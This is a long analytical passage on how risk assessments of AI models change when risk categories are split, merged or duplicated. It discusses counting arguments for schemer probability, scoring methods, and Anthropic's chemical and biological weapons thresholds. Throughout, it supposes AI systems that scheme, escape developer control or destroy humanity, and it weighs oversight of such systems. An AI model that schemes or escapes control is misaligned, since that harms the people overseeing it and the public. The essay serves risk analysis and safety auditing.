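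Weights of this kind pass the duplication test if they come from the training process and not from the list of goals. The information is then in the weights, as with White's test of neutral evidence. Developers typically draw a network's initial parameters from a known probability distribution and shuffle the training data. With the tasks and the algorithm fixed, each possible trained network has some probability of resulting, no matter how it is described. The probability of a schemer is the sum of the probabilities of all the networks that scheme, and naming more goals only divides that sum into smaller parts. If one run in five would produce a schemer, deploying the model in the earlier example is worth 8, whether the list has nine goals or ninety.

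The weights would fail the test if someone gave each named goal an equal share. They could also fail less obviously. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later blog post, uses the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's paradox to show that even a "random" choice from a well-defined set is ambiguous. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The post compares choosing a space of goals to choosing a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

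A reader of the post objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny fraction of almost any space we might choose. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and is open to the same criticism. As an example from biology, the author said that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution produced legs anyway. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it should get less weight the further the space is from how developers train models.

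### What recent measurements show

Researchers have begun to measure how much of parameter space different networks occupy. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move a trained network's parameters in many directions until its outputs differ from the original's by more than a set amount. They use the distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region, expressed as the probability that randomly drawn initial parameters would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

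The method can badly underestimate these sizes, because the directions it samples mostly miss the few in which the region extends furthest. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by searching more in directions where the network's outputs change slowly. They find that networks which fit their training data but do badly on new data occupy smaller regions than networks which generalise. This fits the "volume hypothesis" that training generalises mainly because simple functions take up more of the parameter space. The hypothesis would also explain why the argument about memorising fails.

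Size may not be the only thing that matters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) starts from two results that seem to conflict. Networks found by drawing parameters at random until one fitted the training data generalised poorly, which counts against the volume hypothesis, but volume estimates made with methods from molecular dynamics supported it. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two approaches used different amounts of data. In their own tests on networks with binary parameters, the advantage of gradient-based training over random drawing generally shrank as the training data grew. With little data, then, a weight based on size alone would leave out much of what training does.

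Both papers are evidence against giving every function equal weight, but they measure accuracy on new data, and neither compares schemers with non-schemers. A schemer could be accurate on every test, so accuracy would not show whether a network was in a schemer's region. Researchers could train one network to scheme and another not to, then compare the regions around them, but this would cover only one schemer. To get the total, they would have to add the regions for schemers with other goals. The number of goals would then matter because each separate region adds to the total, though giving the same region two names would not.

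Developers may also be able to change the weights. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks, putting models under time pressure so that extra reasoning is a greater disadvantage, and testing them harder before they understand their situation. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the choice of training algorithm also matters, because some popular alternatives to stochastic gradient descent may partly cancel the advantage of simple functions. Any of these changes could make schemers more or less probable without changing the list of possible goals.

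## Sorting AI failure modes into risk categories

People who assess AI risks group failure modes, the specific ways a system can go wrong, into risk categories such as "cyber offence" or "loss of control". They then score the categories, rank them or compare them with a threshold. Splitting a category can change the result, much as splitting a state can change the verdict of the Laplace rule. But the duplication test is defined for states, and most risk categories are not states.

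### Why risk categories are rarely states

States exclude one another, cover every possibility and lie outside the chooser's control. Risk categories often have none of these properties.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by its cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by its effect, using seven domains that include discrimination, misinformation and weapons. A single event can fall into several domains. For example, using an AI to spread a false story about an ethnic minority causes both misinformation and discrimination. The database probably also contains repetitions, since Slattery and colleagues note that researchers use different words for the same concern.

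MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) announced the first version of its AI risk repository with more than 700 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes version 4, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025. An August 2026 guide to the project's pages lists no later version. The count has more than doubled because the researchers keep adding publications, so its growth doesn't show that the danger has grown as much. In the same guide, the Initiative refers readers who want to know which risks matter most to a survey of experts instead of the database.

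Individual frameworks also omit many risks. MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough one missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them. A developer who used that framework as the list of states in a decision table would have no column for the missing risks.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, which developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects them to test and secure their models. Every developer who signs the code must assess four systemic risks:

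- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

These risks can occur together. A model that escaped human control might attack a power grid and deceive the officials responsible for it, which could count under three of the four headings. The chapter describes its five broader types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping" and notes that one systemic risk can trigger others. Developers must also look for risks beyond the four, such as major accidents and concentration of power.

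Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic reports how each new model compares with its thresholds in a system card. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic considers two threat models for chemical and biological weapons and two for autonomy. The first autonomy threat model covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. The second covers systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. A model that could take over research on new biological weapons might therefore count under both weapons and autonomy.

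Developers can also influence many of the risks on these lists. For instance, a successful biological attack is not a state in a decision about safeguards, because the safeguards may prevent it.

### Turning a list of risks into states

An assessor can build states from a list of risks by restating each heading as an event that will either happen or not happen in a fixed period. "Cyber offence" might become "within a year of release, someone uses the model to shut down a hospital". The states are then the possible combinations of events. Two events give four states, shown here with invented probabilities:

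| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber-attack and loss of control | 1% |
| Cyber-attack only | 3% |
| Loss of control only | 2% |
| Neither | 94% |

The total probability of a cyber-attack is 4 per cent, and that of loss of control is 3 per cent. Adding the two gives 7 per cent, but the probability that at least one happens is 6 per cent, because the sum counts the first row twice.

Combining headings also helps when two distinctions cut across each other. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss two distinctions drawn by their critic Kate Vredenburgh. An AI catastrophe can be decisive, happening all at once, or accumulative, building up over time. It can also end in extinction or leave people alive with very low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues point out that every combination is possible. For example, a sudden nuclear winter could leave survivors at subsistence level,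 and AIs could slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity. Every catastrophe would therefore appear twice in a list with the headings "decisive", "accumulative", "extinction" and "low welfare". Using the four combinations as headings, together with "no catastrophe", avoids this double counting.

The number of combinations doubles with each added event. The four risks named in the EU code give 16 states, and 20 events would give more than a million. To keep the table manageable, the assessor can merge combinations if each available act has the same outcome in all of them.

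The states must also describe facts that the developer's choice doesn't affect. Instead of "a biological attack", the assessor can ask whether anyone will attempt one and whether the safeguards would stop them. Suppose that an attacker cannot succeed without the model:

| | No attempt | Attempt that safeguards would stop | Attempt that safeguards would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | No attack | Attack | Attack |
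| Release with safeguards | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| Withhold the model | No attack | No attack | No attack |

If the developer could only release the model without safeguards or withhold it, the last two columns would be duplicates. They are different states here because the developer can also release it with safeguards.

### Four scoring methods on invented numbers

None of the frameworks above applies the duplication test. The analysis below is original, and all its figures are invented.

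Suppose an assessor estimates a 2 per cent probability that a model escapes its developer's control within a year. She then splits this category into four failure modes, one for each data centre the model could escape from. The modes are mutually exclusive, and each has a probability of 0.5 per cent. They would do the same harm and call for the same response, so they are duplicates.

One method sets a limit for each category. If the limit is 1 per cent, the undivided category fails but each of the four modes passes, so the developer can release a model that is no safer than before. With enough splitting, any risk can pass. Merging has the opposite effect, since two risks of 0.6 per cent pass separately but fail together. To prevent this, the developer can split the limit along with the category, giving each mode 0.25 per cent, or set another limit for the total.

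The European Commission's code requires both each identified risk and the overall systemic risk to be acceptable. This gives some protection against splitting, although developers choose how to assess the overall risk. The code also defines its risk tiers by what a model can do, with risk estimates as an optional addition. A tier based on capability is harder to avoid by splitting. If a model reaches a combined tier for chemical and biological weapons because it can help with either, it will still reach at least one tier after the assessor separates the two.

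Tiers based on probability or expected harm would need more care, because an assessor who splits a category would also have to divide its limit. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, reports that a meeting of experts favoured quantitative tiers, which link dangerous capabilities to expected harm. Nuclear safety and aviation already use such modelling, which shows how much risk a system poses, not just whether it has a dangerous capability.

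Another method gives each category equal weight. Suppose the assessor scores two models from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm in each of five categories and judges the model with the lower average to be safer. When she splits the loss of control category into four copies, each copy keeps the original score.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 | 2 |
| Each of the other four categories | 2 | 4 |
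| Average over five categories | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Average after splitting loss of control | 5 | 3 |

Model X counts as safer before the split and model Y after it. The split raises the weight of loss of control from 20 to 50 per cent, because that category now accounts for four of the eight entries. In general, splitting one of n categories into k parts raises its weight from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Equal weighting has the same fault as the Laplace rule. A team that divided its testing budget equally among the entries in the MIT repository would spend more on topics with many entries, whether or not they were more dangerous. The remedy is to divide the category's original 20 per cent among its parts.

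A third method uses the worst category's score as the overall score. Model X scores 8 for loss of control before the split, and all four copies score 8 after it, so its overall score doesn't change. If the assessor discovered that an escape from one data centre could also disable a power grid, and scored that mode 10, the overall score would rise because this refinement had revealed a more severe harm. Maximin likewise ignores identical copies but responds to refinements that reveal a worse outcome.

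However, this method is unaffected by duplicates only if the scores measure severity alone. Suppose the assessor multiplies severity by probability, and an escape would do 100 units of harm with a probability of 2 per cent. Loss of control then has an expected harm of 2, which makes it worse than cyber offence with an expected harm of 1. After the split, each part of loss of control has an expected harm of only 0.5, so cyber offence becomes the worst category. The ranking would also change if the assessor ignored every category with a probability below 1 per cent, because each part has a probability of only 0.5 per cent.

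The last method adds up the probabilities or expected harms. The four modes, at 0.5 per cent each, have a total probability of 2 per cent and a total expected harm of 2, the same as the original category. The total expected harm can stay the same even if the modes differ in severity. For example, modes that would do 40, 80, 80 and 200 units of harm contribute 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, which also add up to 2.

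Adding the probabilities of overlapping categories counts the overlap twice, but their expected harms can sometimes be added correctly. In the earlier table, suppose a cyber-attack does 50 units of harm, loss of control does 100, and both together do 150. The two headings contribute 4% × 50 = 2 and 3% × 100 = 3, and the total of 5 is correct. But if the two events together would do 400 units of harm, the correct total is 7.5, because their joint harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. This could happen if one systemic risk made another more destructive.

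The total also changes if the assessor estimates the parts inconsistently. The fault-tree experiment suggests that she may give four named modes more total probability than she would give the undivided category.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one axis and bands of severity along the other. The European Commission's code allows developers to present their estimates in this form, with entries as rough as "unlikely" and "high" impact. Developers may also use numerical ranges, risk scores or probability distributions.

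Every boundary between bands acts as a threshold. If "unlikely" means below 1 per cent, an escape with a probability of 2 per cent falls in a higher band, but each of the four modes counts as unlikely. The matrix also has no way to add four unlikely risks.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, argues that a matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the top probability band starts at 10 per cent, the band below it starts at 1 per cent, and the top severity band starts at €10 million. Two equally severe risks with probabilities of 1.1 and 9.9 per cent get the same rating, although one is nine times as likely as the other. An 11 per cent chance of losing €11 million falls in the top band on both scales, while a 9 per cent chance of losing €100 million falls in a lower probability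 band. Yet the expected loss is €1.21 million for the first risk and €9 million for the second. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel argued in 2014 that the matrices used in the oil and gas industry lead to arbitrary decisions.

Narrower bands would reduce these errors, but splitting would still have an effect, because a risk just above any boundary falls below it when divided. An assessor using a matrix should first add up the risks that belong together, then assign the total to a band.

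### Novel and non-novel weapons

Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons are a real example of a split. In the Opus 5 card, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic defines them by who the model could help and what it could help them do:

- **CB-1 (non-novel weapons):** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
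- **CB-2 (novel weapons):** the model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold. On a CB-1 test of virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, against an expert average of 0.221. On a CB-2 test of designing RNA sequences with little information about their origin, its average performance exceeded the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic considers success on this test necessary but not sufficient for novel design, so the result didn't put Opus 5 over the threshold. Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict on evidence that Opus 5 was weaker in this field than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model that it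 had also judged to be below the threshold.

The two categories are not duplicates, because the same act can have different outcomes in each. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, and security against model theft. It believes these measures make the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. They might work less well against a well-resourced team using a model with CB-2 capabilities. The table below uses invented utilities to show how this could affect a decision. It has no column for CB-2 alone, on the assumption that a model able to replace a leading specialist could also help a beginner.

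| | Neither capability | CB-1 only | CB-1 and CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without protections | 10 | −50 | −200 |
| Release with CB-1 protections | 8 | 6 | −40 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each state has a different best act. With a single category for "can help with chemical or biological weapons", the developer would have to treat the last two columns alike. It would then either withhold models that it could release with protections or release models that it should withhold. Splitting the category allows a third verdict, which is to release the model with CB-1 protections. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 5.5, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities and using the same chemical and biological protections as for Opus 5.

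A developer can reach a verdict of "not crossed" and still have doubts. Suppose it knows that the model has CB-1 capabilities and gives probability q to its having CB-2 capabilities too. Releasing the model with protections has an expected utility of 6(1 − q) − 40q = 6 − 46q, which is better than withholding it only if q is below about 13 per cent. The developer should therefore release the model if q is 5 per cent and withhold it if q is 20 per cent, although it might report the same verdict in both cases.

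Anthropic has expressed such doubts about its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports "some uncertainty" about the same threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In an outside review, MCNAIR highlights how much the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated evaluations.

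A further split could separate chemical from biological weapons. All the CB-1 and CB-2 evaluations listed in the Opus 5 card concern biology. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming (testers trying to get dangerous help from a model), though it monitors for chemical risks and blocks the most serious content. A separate chemical category would make this difference in evidence easier to see. The split would be a refinement if chemical and biological risks could call for different protections.

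Anthropic (2026) also records earlier changes to its categories. In March 2025 it replaced its thresholds for AI research with two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress, and described the safeguards for each in more detail. The split was a refinement if the two levels required different safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anyone comparing verdicts from before and after such a revision needs to check whether the model or the definition changed.

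### Survival stories and the probability of doom

Cappelen and colleagues use a list to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their list contains four "survival stories", or ways in which humanity might avoid destruction:

- AI reaches a technical plateau before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- People ban the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Powerful AI systems are aligned with human values.
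- People can reliably detect and disable misaligned systems.

If the list is complete, AI destroys humanity only if every story fails. The probability of doom is therefore the probability that the first story fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 0.9, the probability of doom would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

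The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list leaves out a multipolar future, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and aligned ones restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story. If it also has a 0.9 chance of failing, the probability of doom falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A government that supports a ban on AI development only if the probability is above 0.6 would then no longer support one.

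Whether adding the fifth story should lower the probability of doom depends on what the original list covered. Dung says oversight is the closest of the four stories, but in his scenario AI systems do the work instead of people. If the estimate for oversight left out this possibility, the fifth story adds a chance of survival and the probability of doom should fall. But Cappelen and colleagues suggest a broad reading of oversight that includes using AI systems to control stronger ones. If the estimate already covered such methods, the fifth story counts at least part of the same chance twice.

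A consistent split would leave the result at 0.66. Suppose oversight has a 0.1 chance of succeeding after the other three stories have failed, divided equally between control by people and control by AI systems. Control by people then fails with probability 0.95, and if it does, control by AI systems fails with probability 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.947. The product is 0.9, the same as for the undivided story.

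If every story is assigned 0.9, the result depends on how many stories the assessor lists. Reducing the four stories to two, "AI never becomes powerful enough" and "powerful AI does not destroy us", would give 0.81. Seven stories would give a probability below one half, and 22 would give one below one tenth. The error resembles the one in the counting argument for schemers, except that here a longer list makes doom seem less likely.

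A new story also needs its own estimate of how likely it is to fail. The multipolar story matters only if the others have failed, and if the alignment story fails because every powerful system is misaligned, there are no aligned systems to restrain the others. Even if some are aligned, Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity, or that aligned systems might be less capable. Any of these would make the multipolar story more likely to fail.

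Cappelen and colleagues describe their list as one useful way of "carving up the space of futures". They accept that it gives an upper bound on the risk, because there may be ways to survive that they haven't considered. They doubt that the overestimate is large and compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for not coming. People have much less experience with AI than with parties, so the comparison is less reassuring. Cappelen and colleagues also note that their list is not meant to cover every way humanity could fail. For example, the United States and China might go to war over AI before anyone builds a powerful system.

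### Auditing a risk assessment

The table below shows how replacing a category with duplicates affects each method. Apart from the published criticism of risk matrices, its conclusions are original analysis.

| Method | Does it respect duplication? | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability limit for each category | No | Divide the limit among the parts, or limit the total as well |
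| Equal weight for each category | No | Divide the original weight among the parts |
| Risk matrix with probability bands | No | Add related risks before assigning a band |
| Worst category, scored by severity alone | Yes | Look for more severe failure modes within each category |
| Total probability or expected harm | Yes, if the estimates for the parts are consistent | Count overlaps once and allow for combinations that do extra harm |
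| Survival stories, each with the same chance of failure | No | Estimate each story's chance of failure given that the earlier ones have failed |

An auditor can check a particular assessment as follows:

1. List the decisions that the assessment could affect, such as releasing a model, adding safeguards or withholding it.
2. Check whether the categories overlap, can occur together or leave anything out. If the assessor adds their probabilities, ask for the probability of each combination that matters.
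3. Split each category into two parts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and calculate the result again. Then merge any two categories that would do the same harm and call for the same response. Neither change should affect the decision.
4. For each split the assessor has actually made, ask which act would have different outcomes in the two parts. If there is none, the parts are duplicates. If there is one, check that the evidence covers both parts.
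5. Compare the estimates for the parts with an estimate for the whole category, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the parts.
6. Find out how much doubt lies behind each verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed", and whether that doubt would change the decision.
7. If the categories have changed since the last assessment, assess the old model with the new categories. If its verdict changes without any new evidence about the model, the cause is the new list or its definitions.
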